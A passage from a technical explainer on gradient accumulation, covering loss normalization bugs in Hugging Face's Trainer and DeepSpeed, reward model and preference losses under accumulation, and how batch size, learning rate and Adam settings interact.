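The first layout weights tokens equally and the last weights examples equally. The middle layout does neither, and the 30-token text gets the most weight only because it shares a micro-batch with a shorter text. An engineer who moved the same recipe to a GPU with more memory would change the objective without knowing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that accumulation can reverse the balance between short and long sequences.

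A developer who wants equal weight per example can average the loss within each sequence, add up these averages, and divide by the number of sequences in the whole batch. Every text in the table would then get 25% of the weight in all three layouts. In the forum thread *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size*, a user did something similar, averaging within each sequence and then across sequences. The thread's title describes the same problem in evaluation, which also requires combining averages from batches with different numbers of tokens.

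### Wrong constants after the fix

The shared count made the division more complicated. The program could now divide by the number of targets or by the number of steps, depending on the model and the loss function, and exactly one of several components had to do it. Most of the errors that followed multiplied the whole gradient by a wrong constant, which leaves the relative weights of the tokens intact and can be corrected under plain SGD by changing the learning rate. The mean-of-means error also changes the gradient's direction, so changing the learning rate can't correct it.

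The first case appeared within weeks, when users of Transformers 4.46.1 reported in *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer* that the loss was multiplied by the number of accumulation steps. In the discussion of ArthurZucker's change, muellerzr explained that the Trainer did this on purpose, because Accelerate would divide the loss by the same number before computing the gradient. By this account, the gradient was correct and only the displayed loss was inflated. One user had already asked whether to lower the learning rate to compensate, but doing so would have made a correct update too small.

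*fix qwen3 vl gradient accumulation*, by the Unsloth developer mmathew23 (November 2025), corrected the opposite mistake. Transformers 4.57 marked some models that process images and text, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, as not accepting extra loss arguments. The Trainer therefore divided their loss by the number of accumulation steps, although Unsloth's software had already scaled it. With 8 steps, the loss and its gradient would be one eighth of the correct size.

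An error in the token count lasted until May 2026. The first token of a text is not a target for a language model, so an early version of the 2024 fix left the first position of every sequence out of the count. Reviewers objected that this would be wrong for other kinds of models, such as classifiers. The Trainer later counted the first position for language models too, until *Fix num_items_in_batch over-counting for causal LM losses* removed it from their count. The Trainer now checks which loss function a model uses to decide what to count.

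This error was tiny for long texts. With 1,000-token texts, the program divided by 1,000 instead of 999 per text, which made the gradient 0.1% too small. For Atry's two samples, it would have divided by 112 instead of 110, making the gradient 1.8% too small. In fine-tuning that leaves the prompt out of the loss, the first position already has the label −100, so the count was correct.

A case from June 2026 combined a wrong constant with wrong weights. It involved label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct token slightly less than 100% probability. A user of a development version of Transformers trained a tiny model with 8 examples per update, first as one batch and then as 8 micro-batches of 1. At the first three updates, the lengths of the gradients were:

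| Update | One batch of 8 | Eight micro-batches of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.95 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 3.01 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 8.6 |

The Trainer had a shared count available, so it did not divide by the number of steps. But it never passed the count to the separate label smoothing code, which still averaged over each micro-batch's own tokens. The program therefore added eight averages without dividing by eight. On its own, this error would have made the ratio at the first update exactly 8, because both runs started from the same weights. The remaining factor of about 1.13 comes from the mean-of-means error, since some texts were shorter than others. Passing the shared count to the label smoothing code brought the ratio back to 1.

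That comparison is also a good test for any training program. A reviewer of muellerzr's original fix had suggested an automatic test of gradient norms. An engineer can take one batch of texts with very different lengths, turn off gradient clipping and any random parts of the model, and compute the gradient with and without accumulation. If the two gradients differ only in scale, a constant is wrong somewhere. If their directions differ by more than rounding error, the program is weighting the data differently or leaving some of it out.

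## When accumulation reproduces a large batch in reward model training

In reward model training, averaging the micro-batches' average losses gives the same gradient as one large batch whenever every micro-batch holds the same number of comparisons. This is because each comparison adds one term to the loss, however long its responses are. The same calculation gives the wrong gradient for a language model because micro-batches hold different numbers of tokens.

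### Equal micro-batches

Suppose an update uses N comparisons in K micro-batches of n each, so that N = K × n, and let Lᵢ be the loss on comparison i. The program averages the n losses in each micro-batch, then averages the K results. Each loss gets a weight of 1/n in its micro-batch and 1/K in the final average, so the total is

(1/K) × (1/n) × (L₁ + … + L_N) = (1/N) × (L₁ + … + L_N)

This is the loss of one large batch. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the weights don't change until the program has processed every micro-batch, so the gradients match too.

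For example, suppose two micro-batches each contain two comparisons. One has 50-token responses with losses of 0.9 and 0.5, and the other has 2,000-token responses with losses of 0.4 and 0.2. The micro-batch averages, 0.7 and 0.3, average to 0.5, the same as the average of all four losses. With a next-token loss averaged over the tokens in each micro-batch, each token in the short responses would have counted 40 times as much as one in the long responses.

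The proof assumes that a comparison's loss depends only on its own two responses. Language models normally meet this condition because they normalize each token's hidden state separately, whereas many image classifiers normalize using averages over the micro-batch. Padding could still break the condition, because programs pad short responses to the length of the longest one in the micro-batch. Regrouping the comparisons therefore changes the padding, and the scores stay the same only if the model ignores the padding and the program reads each score at the last real token.

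Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also makes the gradients differ, because each layout draws different random patterns. Neither gradient is better on average. Hugging Face says that RewardTrainer, the reward model class in its TRL library, turns dropout off by default.

### Unequal numbers of comparisons

The mean-of-means error returns when micro-batches hold different numbers of comparisons. Suppose one micro-batch holds the 6 comparisons from a ranking of four responses, with an average loss of 0.7, and another holds the 36 from a ranking of nine, with an average loss of 0.5. The correct average is (6 × 0.7 + 36 × 0.5)/42, or about 0.529. Averaging the two averages gives 0.60, because it weights each comparison in the smaller micro-batch six times as heavily as each one in the larger (1/12 versus 1/72).

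A developer might want this result. InstructGPT's developers deliberately gave every prompt equal weight, and the average of averages does the same here because each micro-batch happens to hold one prompt. If a second ranking of four responses joins the first in its micro-batch, the two short rankings get 25% of the weight each and the long one gets 50%. These weights match neither equal weight per prompt, which would give each ranking a third, nor equal weight per comparison, which would give them 12.5%, 12.5% and 75%.

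To weight comparisons equally, the program should add up their losses and divide by the number of comparisons in the whole update. To weight prompts equally, it should average the losses within each prompt, add up these averages and divide by the number of prompts in the update. Fireworks AI, a company that runs training for customers, divides the accumulated gradient by a count just before the optimizer step, so the total isn't needed in advance. Its recipe for DPO divides by the number of sequences to give every pair equal weight. If that count includes both responses in each pair, the gradient is half the average per comparison, but the pairs still have equal weight.

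Packing can also produce unequal counts. Some programs fill each micro-batch up to a token limit to avoid wasting memory on padding. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a micro-batch could hold 16 comparisons with 256 tokens per response, or 2 comparisons with 2,048 tokens per response. Averaging the two micro-batch averages would give each long comparison eight times the weight of a short one. The error here gives too much weight to comparisons between long responses, whereas in language model training it gives too much weight to tokens in short texts.

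Filtering is harmless if it happens before the program forms batches. By default, RewardTrainer removes any comparison with a response longer than 1,024 tokens, and Hugging Face lists this under data preprocessing. A filter that acts on finished micro-batches can weight comparisons unequally. If it leaves one comparison in a micro-batch of 8 and the program divides the summed loss by the number left, that comparison counts eight times as much as one in a full micro-batch. Dividing by the original 8 avoids this but makes the gradient somewhat smaller.

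A dataset rarely divides evenly into batches, so the last update of a pass is often incomplete. With 10,003 comparisons, micro-batches of 8 and 32 accumulation steps, there are 39 full updates of 256 comparisons and a final update of 19, split into micro-batches of 8, 8 and 3. Averaging the three micro-batch averages gives each comparison in the smallest one 2.7 times the weight of a comparison in the other two. If the program divides by the planned 32 steps instead of the actual 3, the gradient also shrinks to 9% of its proper size.

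RewardTrainer keeps incomplete batches by default. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee asked whether a reported problem with the last accumulation step still existed, but the only reply came from a user with the same questions. The problem should do little harm in this example because it affects one update in 40.

### Who divides by the number of steps

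After averaging the loss over each micro-batch's comparisons, the program also has to divide by the number of accumulation steps. Since the 2024 fix for language models, Hugging Face's Trainer does not always do this. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the Trainer should still divide when a custom loss does not use the shared count of prediction targets, which is correct for a pairwise average over micro-batches of equal size.

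However, the Trainer's check for whether a model can use the shared count can give the wrong result. A user quoted the code for this check in the forum thread *Model_accepts_loss_kwargs detection based on **kwargs is too permissive*. Unless the model explicitly specifies whether it can use the count, the check passes whenever the model's forward function accepts arbitrary extra arguments, even though those arguments may have nothing to do with the loss. The Trainer can then leave the division to a loss function that never performs it, so the program adds K averages without dividing by K.

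Pairwise losses are vulnerable to this because they often ignore the shared count. The example DPO loss function in Hugging Face's *Training customization* accepts the count but returns the average over pairs without using it. This gives the right gradient only if the Trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps.

Engineers can also pass the Trainer a separate loss function instead of writing a subclass. In that case the Trainer skips its own normalization, as Hugging Face's *Trainer features* warns, and the function has to do all of it. With 8 equal micro-batches, a loss function that returns a plain average over comparisons gives these results:

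| How the engineer supplies the loss | Trainer's division | Resulting gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass, Trainer treats the count as unused | by 8 | correct |
| Subclass, Trainer treats the count as used | can be missing | can be 8 times too large |
| Separate loss function | none | 8 times too large |

Dividing by the shared count can also give the wrong loss. jiosephlee assumed that the count equals the batch size times the number of steps. This is true for a classifier with one label per example, but for a language model the Trainer counts target tokens. With two 1,000-token responses per comparison, dividing a pairwise loss by a count of all their tokens would make it about 2,000 times too small. The confusion is understandable, since laurb (2024), another forum user, had complained soon after the fix that nothing explained how a custom loss should use the new count.

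*使用 TRL 训练Reward Model奖励模型* (2025), a Chinese tutorial on training reward models with TRL, reprints an older version of RewardTrainer's source code. That version averages the loss over the micro-batch's comparisons and has no argument for a shared count, so it also depends on the Trainer to divide by the number of steps. Hugging Face's current documentation describes RewardTrainer as a wrapper around the Trainer and defines its loss as an average over comparisons. It does not explain how the class normalizes that loss under accumulation, so engineers would need to test their installed version to find out.

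### Adding a term that averages over tokens

A team may add a language modeling loss to the pairwise loss, so that the reward model keeps more of what the original model learned about text. The combined loss for one update is

L = (1/N) × (sum of pairwise losses) + λ × (1/T) × (sum of token losses)

where N is the number of comparisons, T is the number of target tokens and λ sets the strength of the added term. The two parts need different divisors. Suppose two micro-batches hold 4 comparisons each, but one has 400 target tokens and the other has 3,600. Averaging the micro-batch averages gives the correct pairwise part, but in the language modeling part, each token in the first micro-batch counts nine times as much as one in the second.

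Using T for both parts would also be wrong. Fireworks AI divides by the number of tokens by default. If applied to a pairwise loss, this default would still weight the comparisons within one update equally, but an update with 2,000-token responses would have a gradient one-tenth as large as one with 200-token responses, all else being equal. The default would also change the balance between the pairwise loss and the added term.

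The simplest solution is to sum each kind of loss separately and give each sum its own divisor. Another is to average the language modeling loss within each response before averaging over responses. Every comparison then contributes one term to each part of the loss, so accumulation reproduces the large batch as long as every micro-batch has the same number of comparisons. This changes the objective, because tokens in short responses now count more than tokens in long ones.

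### Losses that depend on several examples

Some preference losses cannot be divided into one term per comparison. *ResponseRank* ranks several comparisons by how strongly annotators seem to prefer one response, and its loss depends on that order. Response times can indicate the strength, since people tend to decide faster when a preference is strong. If s is the margin of a comparison, the Plackett-Luce model gives the comparison's probability of ranking first as e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the comparisons in the ranking. The model repeats this calculation for second place among the remaining comparisons, and so on. An extra item with a fixed score of 0 always comes last, which pushes every margin above zero.

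Each step's denominator contains several comparisons, so they have to be in the same micro-batch. The paper gives an example with four comparisons whose margins are 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Working out the loss for three ways of splitting them gives:

| Layout | Total loss |
|---|---|
| One ranking of four | 3.15 |
| Two rankings of two | 2.04 |
| Four separate comparisons | 1.30 |

When each comparison is treated separately, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, as the paper proves. When a ranking of four comparisons is split into two pairs, four of the six relations between comparisons are lost, so the gradient changes direction as well as size. Changing the number that the loss is divided by cannot restore those relations.

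In tests on artificial data, *ResponseRank* used the ordering to match a Bradley-Terry model's performance while training on 61% to 83% as much data. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the timing information. Its training program therefore packs complete rankings into batches and splits a ranking only where necessary. Smaller rankings were sometimes more robust to noisy response times, so a team may choose to split larger ones. In that case it should specify a fixed ranking size in the recipe, or the objective will depend on GPU memory.

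Penalizing the square of a batch's average score, to keep scores near zero, has a similar problem. Suppose one comparison has scores of 3 and 1, and another has −1 and −3. The average of all four is zero, so a single batch has no penalty. If each comparison is its own micro-batch, the averages are 2 and −2, and the average penalty is 4. If a micro-batch holds n independent scores with mean μ and variance σ², its expected penalty is μ² + σ²/n. Smaller micro-batches therefore also push the scores closer together, which may be unintended.

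TRL's option for centering rewards avoids this problem. An older version of Hugging Face's TRL documentation gives the penalty as (r₁ + r₂)², where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses in one comparison. The current documentation cites the same source and recommends a coefficient of 0.01. In the example above, the penalty before applying the coefficient is 16 for each comparison, whether or not the comparisons share a micro-batch, so accumulation reproduces it exactly.

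Reward models built on mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks (experts), can also have a batch-dependent loss term. Developers often add a loss to keep the load even across experts, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* recommends it for preference training. The usual version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average routing probability. If one micro-batch sends all its tokens to one expert and the next sends all its tokens to another, the combined load on the two is even, but each micro-batch gets the penalty for a very uneven load.

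The same documentation describes a batch-dependent estimate in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model on single responses labeled good or bad. KTO compares each response with an estimate of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The program computes this estimate by pairing each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the batch. Hugging Face recommends at least 4 examples per step and an effective batch size of 16 to 128, and warns that a large effective batch does not correct an estimate made from too few examples per step. With 4 examples per step and 16 accumulation steps, the update uses 64 examples, but each drift estimate uses only 4, so its standard error is about four times what 64 independent examples would give. The estimate enters the loss through a sigmoid, so averaging the micro-batch losses afterward does not remove the effect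 of that error.

Contrastive learning, a common way to train text embedding models, depends even more on the micro-batch. The model learns to match each text with its partner, and the partners of the other texts in the batch serve as wrong answers. A batch of 256 gives each text 255 wrong answers, while 32 micro-batches of 8 give it only 7. A model that scores every candidate equally has a loss of log 256, or about 5.5, in the large batch and log 8, or about 2.1, in the small ones. Very large batches are therefore recommended for contrastive learning partly because they make the task harder, which they don't do in Bradley-Terry training on fixed pairs.

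### Scoring the two responses in separate passes

An ordinary comparison contains two responses, and training programs normally keep them together. Hugging Face's example of how to assemble such batches explains that the model needs to see both. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.collate_fn* alternates preferred and rejected responses, while the DPO example in TRL puts all the preferred responses before all the rejected ones. The order matters if a program splits a batch after arranging it. With four comparisons in TRL's order, the first half of the batch contains only preferred responses. A loss function that split this half in two would compare the preferred response to prompt 1 with the preferred response to prompt 3. Dividing the comparisons into micro-batches before arranging the responses prevents this.

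Programs keep the pair together because the gradient of each score depends on both scores. Both gradients contain the Bradley-Terry prediction error, w, which depends on the margin between the scores. Programs usually store the activations of both responses until they have calculated the margin, then compute both gradients. The older RewardTrainer code called the model separately for each response but combined the scores in one loss, so it still needed both sets of activations.

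An engineer whose GPU can't hold a whole pair can compute the gradient in two passes. In the first pass, the program scores both responses without storing activations and calculates w. In the second, it runs the preferred response alone and computes the gradient of −w × r_preferred, treating w as a constant. It then frees that memory, runs the other response and adds the gradient of w × r_other. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, w is 0.31, so the two terms are −0.31 × r_preferred and 0.31 × r_other. The sum of their gradients is exactly the Bradley-Terry gradient, provided dropout is off and the weights don't change between passes.

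The method cuts activation memory roughly in half when the responses are equally long. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass increases total computation by about a third. Omitting w would make the extra pass unnecessary but would change the loss, so that training would push scores apart just as strongly on comparisons the model had already learned as on new ones.

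Two passes also handle rankings and penalties that don't fit in one micro-batch. In the first pass, the program scores every response in the effective batch and calculates the derivative of the full loss with respect to each score. In the second, it processes the responses again in small groups, using these derivatives as fixed weights. This gives the same gradient as one large batch for any loss that depends on the model only through its scores. Contrastive learning uses a version of this method, usually called gradient caching, with embeddings in place of scores.

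Splitting a pair can produce the wrong gradient if the program scales the two halves differently. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation (#8245)* corrected an error in losses that combined a forward pass through DeepSpeed's wrapper with one through the model inside it. DeepSpeed had divided only the gradient from the wrapper by the number of accumulation steps. The commit does not mention reward models, but the error would affect a program that scored preferred responses through the wrapper and the others through the inner model. With 8 steps, it would compute −w × (∇r_preferred/8 − ∇r_other). The part shared by the two score gradients would no longer cancel, and much of each update would go into lowering the scores of all similar responses.

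### Updating on the two responses in turn

Accumulating the gradients of the two responses is different from making a separate update for each. Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, analyzed this difference for reinforcement learning, where an update typically makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Let L⁺ be the loss for preferred responses and L⁻ the loss for dispreferred ones. A simplified version of their calculation has one SGD update on L⁻ followed by one on L⁺, both with learning rate ε. The second gradient comes from weights that have already moved, so to second order the combined change is

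−ε(∇L⁺ + ∇L⁻) + ε² H⁺∇L⁻

where H⁺ is the Hessian of L⁺. Accumulation gives only the first part. If the order of the two updates is random, the average of the extra term is ½ε² times the gradient of ∇L⁺ · ∇L⁻. Updating in turn therefore tends to move the weights toward places where the two gradients point in more similar directions, so that a step which helps with the preferred responses also helps with the others.

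Shigida and Yu argue that the effect could be noticeable because reinforcement learning programs usually sample few responses per update. In a preliminary experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on correct solutions to school mathematics problems and on versions with inserted errors. Training diverged with accumulated gradients but not with alternating updates. But the alternating run used half the learning rate rather than the planned factor of 1/√2, and the lower rate alone might have prevented the divergence.

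The experiment gives little reason to alternate updates in reward model training. In the earlier example of two similar responses, the difference between the score gradients had a length of only 1.4, but separate updates would each use a gradient of length about 10, before multiplying by w. The first update would raise the scores of both responses, and the second would mostly undo this. Adam would also divide by the size of these large gradients, so the model would probably learn the difference between the responses more slowly. The program would also have to recalculate w before the second update, because the first changes the margin.

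### Testing a reward model trainer

The test for language model training programs, which compares the gradient of one batch with and without accumulation, also works for reward models. RewardTrainer logs the gradient norm before clipping, so a simple version of the test needs no new code. With a dataset of exactly 32 comparisons, the first update uses all of them regardless of shuffling. On one GPU, the engineer can run one update with a single micro-batch of 32, one with 4 micro-batches of 8, and one with 32 micro-batches of 1.

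A few default settings would spoil the comparison between runs. A new reward model's scalar head starts with random weights, so every run should load the same saved copy. By default, RewardTrainer logs only every 10 updates and uses 16-bit precision, so the engineer should log every update and switch to 32-bit. The responses should vary widely in length but stay under the 1,024-token limit, or RewardTrainer will remove some preference pairs. Dropout should stay off.

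If the gradient is 4 times as long with 4 micro-batches as with a single batch, and 32 times as long with 32, no part of the program is dividing by the number of steps. If it is one quarter and one thirty-second as long, two parts are dividing by that number. Equal lengths are a good sign but do not guarantee equal directions. To check the direction, the engineer has to save the gradients and calculate their cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of their lengths), which should be 1 apart from rounding.

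A dataset of 25 comparisons tests whether accumulation handles micro-batches of unequal size. With micro-batches of 8, the last one holds a single comparison, which gets eight times the weight of each of the others if the program averages the micro-batch means. The accumulated gradient should match the gradient from one batch of all 25. Any penalty or language modeling term in the recipe should be on during both this test and the equal-size test, because accumulation can be correct for the pairwise loss but wrong for an added term.

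## Whether batch size, learning rate and loss scale can be traded for one another

Most recipes use AdamW, which largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, so an engineer who finds a program multiplying the loss by 8 has little need to change the learning rate to compensate. If the batch size differs from the recipe's, there are only approximate rules for adjusting the learning rate, and they disagree.

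### Loss scale and learning rate

Summing the losses of B comparisons instead of averaging them makes the gradient B times as large. Under plain SGD, dividing the learning rate by B undoes the change, provided every batch holds B comparisons and training doesn't use gradient clipping.

Adam divides m, its running average of gradients, by √v, where v is the running average of their squares. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out that multiplying every gradient by c multiplies m by c and v by c², so the factor cancels:

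(c × m) / √(c² × v) = m / √v

Adam mostly cancels changes in loss scale, so if the loss is multiplied by 8, dividing the learning rate by 8 to compensate makes the steps about eight times too short. The cancellation isn't exact because of the small constant ε, some forms of weight decay, and clipping.

Adam divides by √v + ε, and multiplying the gradients by c has the same effect as dividing ε by c. This seldom matters with the default ε of 10⁻⁸, because a gradient of length 0.3 spread over a billion weights has a typical entry of about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times larger than ε. But if a program mistakenly divides a pairwise loss by a token count of 2,000, the typical entry drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and ε shortens the steps to about a third of their proper length.

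Coupled weight decay adds a multiple of each weight to its gradient before Adam processes it, so multiplying the loss by 8 makes the decay 8 times weaker relative to the loss gradient. AdamW applies decay in a separate step, which the loss scale doesn't affect. That step multiplies the decay coefficient by the learning rate, so changing the learning rate also changes the decay.

Clipping causes the most trouble in practice. If the true gradients of three updates have lengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6, all are below the usual clipping limit of 1. An eightfold scaling error inflates them to 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8, and the program clips each to 1. The third gradient should count four times as much as the first in Adam's running average, but after clipping they count equally. Under Adam, this is equivalent to clipping the correct gradients at 0.125, which isn't always harmful, but the engineer wouldn't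 know it was happening.

For Adam to cancel a loss factor, the factor must also stay constant over all updates, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes. Token counts vary, so dividing pairwise losses by them creates an imbalance between long and short responses that Adam can't undo, because it divides the updates from both by nearly the same √v.

A single change in loss scale in the middle of a run also has a lasting effect, because m adapts within tens of updates and v takes thousands. If a long run resumes with a loss 8 times as large, a steady underlying gradient and no gradient clipping, the steps grow to about 4.8 times their normal length within 20 updates. After 700 updates, they are still 1.4 times their normal length.

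### Learning rate and batch size

With SGD, the usual rule is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Two updates on batches of 32 comparisons at a learning rate of η move the weights by nearly the same amount as one update on all 64 at 2η, as long as the gradient hardly changes between the two updates. The random part of the movement has the same variance in both cases.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu et al., 2022) derives a square-root rule for Adam, in which multiplying the batch size by k calls for multiplying the learning rate by √k. When noise dominates the gradient, the denominator in Adam's update, √v, is mostly noise, so it shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. A batch k times as large therefore makes the useful part of each step √k times as long, but leaves only 1/k as many updates over the same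 data. Raising the learning rate by √k compensates for the remaining loss of progress.

The full rule also changes Adam's other settings. Let β₁ and β₂ be the shares of the old m and v that Adam keeps at each update. The rule multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by k and divides ε by √k. If β₁ and β₂ start at the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, making the batch 8 times as large changes them to 0.2 and 0.992. Beyond a tenfold increase, β₁ would be negative, so the rule can't apply in this form. In tests on small photographs, Malladi and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 and found a performance gap of at most 3%.

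*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar exponent, with the best learning rate rising as the 0.558 power of the batch size. The experiment used a 208-million-parameter language model, 10.4 billion training tokens and batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. With the learning rate tuned, the final loss differed by at most 0.004 across batch sizes, so all of them were below the critical batch size. But the optimizer was MuonH, which keeps the norm of each weight matrix fixed, so the result is only indirect evidence about Adam.

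Both rules fail at large batch sizes. In the 2018 theory, the best learning rate for SGD levels off as the batch grows. A rate tuned on a very small batch and scaled by the linear rule to batch size B is 1 + B/B_noise times the best rate for B, where B_noise is the noise scale. When B equals the noise scale, the scaled rate is twice the best one, and any higher rate makes the loss rise on average.

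For Adam, the best rate eventually falls. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, approximated Adam by sign descent and derived

best rate = 2 × peak rate / (√(B_noise/B) + √(B/B_noise))

Here B_noise is a noise scale defined for sign updates. The best learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size at first, peaks at the noise scale and then declines. Larger batches make the signs more consistent from one update to the next. The decrease in loss from following the slope grows in proportion to this consistency, but the increase from overshooting, when many weights move together, grows with its square. The square-root rule gives a rate 1 + B/B_noise times the best one, the same factor as for the linear rule with SGD.

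Li and colleagues tested many combinations of batch size and learning rate on image classifiers and language models. The best learning rate rose with batch size up to a peak, then fell. The peak moved to larger batch sizes as training progressed. In their theory, the best learning rate levels off at extremely large batch sizes.

Even below the critical batch size, no scaling rule seems to work everywhere. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* tested 216 combinations of scaling rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, using AdamW together with Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices. For the image classifier, the best combination raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size. This also worked best for the language model with batches of up to about 512,000 tokens, but at 1 and 2 million tokens it was better to keep the learning rates fixed and increase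 the weight decay on the matrices in proportion to the batch size.

### Small batches instead of accumulation

An engineer can also update the weights after every micro-batch instead of accumulating gradients. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. They tried four optimizers and tuned the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ together for each batch size. All four optimizers reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size. Badly chosen settings also raised the loss much less at small batch sizes than at large ones.

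In this comparison, the training data allowed about 1.2 million updates at a batch size of 1 but only 286 at 4,096. Large batches probably did worse partly because they had too few updates, which would also be a problem in a short reward model run.

In a larger test, Marek and colleagues tuned the learning rate for two 124-million-parameter models and found that one trained with Adam at a batch size of 1 matched one trained with AdamW at a batch size of 512. At 1.3 billion parameters, the small batch did better, but this is weaker evidence because the large-batch run used published default settings.

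Good results at small batch sizes depended on β₂. A β₂ of 0.95 makes v an average over roughly the last 20 updates. That covers about 10,000 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 20 at a batch size of 1, which makes v very noisy. Marek and colleagues therefore keep the amount of data in the average constant:

new β₂ = old β₂ ^ (new batch size / old batch size)

Under this rule, reducing the batch size from 512 to 1 raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. They used the rule to repeat an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, and the difference disappeared. The choice of β₂ could also explain why Bergsma and colleagues saw a higher loss at very small batch sizes.

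The best learning rate changed surprisingly little. It rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, whereas the square-root rule predicts a factor of 32. If this held as a power law, the exponent would be about 0.16. The following table gives the resulting changes to the learning rate for two changes of batch size:

| Rule | Batch size 64 to 512 | Batch size 256 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
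| Linear (SGD) | × 8 | × 0.03 |
| Exponent of 0.558 (MuonH) | × 3.2 | × 0.14 |
| Square root (Adam) | × 2.8 | × 0.18 |
| Trend in Marek and colleagues (Adam) | × 1.4 | × 0.58 |

When dropping accumulation cuts the batch from 256 comparisons to 8, the two Adam rows give learning rates that differ by a factor of about three. A short search between those rates would be safer than relying on either.

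Marek and colleagues call accumulation wasteful because it uses several backward passes for one update without reaching a lower loss. Accumulation also takes memory to store the accumulated gradient. Without it, a program can update each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then discard that gradient. Ordinary clipping prevents this saving because it needs the length of the whole gradient before any weight changes.

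They recommend the smallest batch size that keeps the hardware fully busy. They recommend gradient accumulation only when several devices hold copies of the model and the connection between them is too slow. They don't recommend a batch size of 1 in practice, because batch sizes of 1 and 2 reduced hardware efficiency by roughly 30 to 70%.

Rounding can also erase small updates. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can store a weight near 0.02 only in steps of about 0.00012. If a program keeps its only copy of the weights in this format, adding 0.00001 leaves such a weight unchanged, however many times it is repeated. One large accumulated update might be big enough to change the weight. Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by storing weights in 32 bits or by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct.

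### Why the result may not carry over to reward models

A batch of size 1 in these experiments contained between 511 and 2,047 prediction targets, so its equivalent in reward modeling might be a batch of many comparisons. With only one comparison in the batch, a wrong label means the whole gradient pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

Marek and colleagues' explanation also may not apply to reward models. They suggest that small batches work well because language model training stops far from the minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is still large relative to the noise. They expect larger batches to be useful near the minimum. A reward model trained on labels with a lot of disagreement could approach its best achievable loss within one pass, and its gradients would then be mostly noise.

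In the closest test, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on mathematics problems for five passes. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 1 worked when they raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.997. Small batches can therefore work when training starts from an already trained language model, but this run used the next-token loss rather than the Bradley-Terry loss, and it repeated the data.

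One general reason to expect moderately small batches to work in reward modeling is that Adam already averages gradients through m. When β₁ is 0.9 and the weights barely change, m is as noisy as the gradient of a batch 19 times as large. Batches of 8 and 64 comparisons then give averages about as precise as those from 152 and 1,216 comparisons. Accumulation adds further averaging. The equivalence applies only to m, because Adam computes v from the noisier gradients of single batches.

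### A run of 64,000 comparisons

Suppose a team trains a reward model for one pass over 64,000 comparisons. A batch size of 64 gives 1,000 updates, and a batch size of 512 gives 125. Since an Adam update moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, a rate of 10⁻⁵ lets a weight move up to about 0.01 in the first run but only 0.00125 in the second. The square-root rule multiplies the second run's learning rate by √8, which raises its limit to about 0.0035.

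A limit of 0.0035 can be enough if gradients are noisy, because few weights move steadily in one direction and the larger batch makes their steps more consistent. But a weight whose gradient always has the same sign would still move only about a third as far as with the smaller batch. An engineer who leaves the learning rate unchanged may wrongly conclude that a batch size of 512 is bad for reward models, when the problem was that the weights hadn't moved far enough.

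With the default β₂ of 0.999, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 updates, which is the whole run at a batch size of 64 and eight times the length of the run at 512. Kingma and Ba show that as β₂ approaches 1, this average, once corrected for starting at zero, becomes a plain average of all the squared gradients so far. After the 125 updates of the run at 512, the newest gradient has 13% more weight than the first.

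An unusual gradient at the start can therefore affect the entire short run. A new reward model has a random scalar head, so its first gradients may be atypical. If the first gradient is ten times as large as the rest and isn't clipped, steps are still about 24% too short at update 125. In the longer run, they are only 3% too short at update 1,000. Applying the rule from Marek and colleagues to the larger batch gives a β₂ of 0.992, so v again averages over about 64,000 comparisons. That still covers all of the data in the short run, so an engineer who wants the early gradients to decay out of v would need a lower value, such as 0.95.

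A learning rate schedule set in updates also needs adjusting when the batch size changes. A warmup of 100 updates, in which the learning rate rises from zero, takes up 10% of the run at a batch size of 64 and 80% at 512. A linear decay planned for the 1,000 updates at 64 would have lowered the rate by only 12.5% when the run at 512 ended. Setting the lengths of both as fractions of the run avoids these problems. Marek and colleagues used the first 5% of pretraining for warmup, which here would be 50 updates at a batch size of 64 and about 6 at 512.

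Some warmup is useful with Adam because the first update would otherwise move every weight by the full learning rate. At that update, m and √v come from the same gradient, so each weight's step depends only on the sign of its gradient, however unreliable that sign is. With a small batch, many of these signs are wrong.

### Batch size with low-rank adapters

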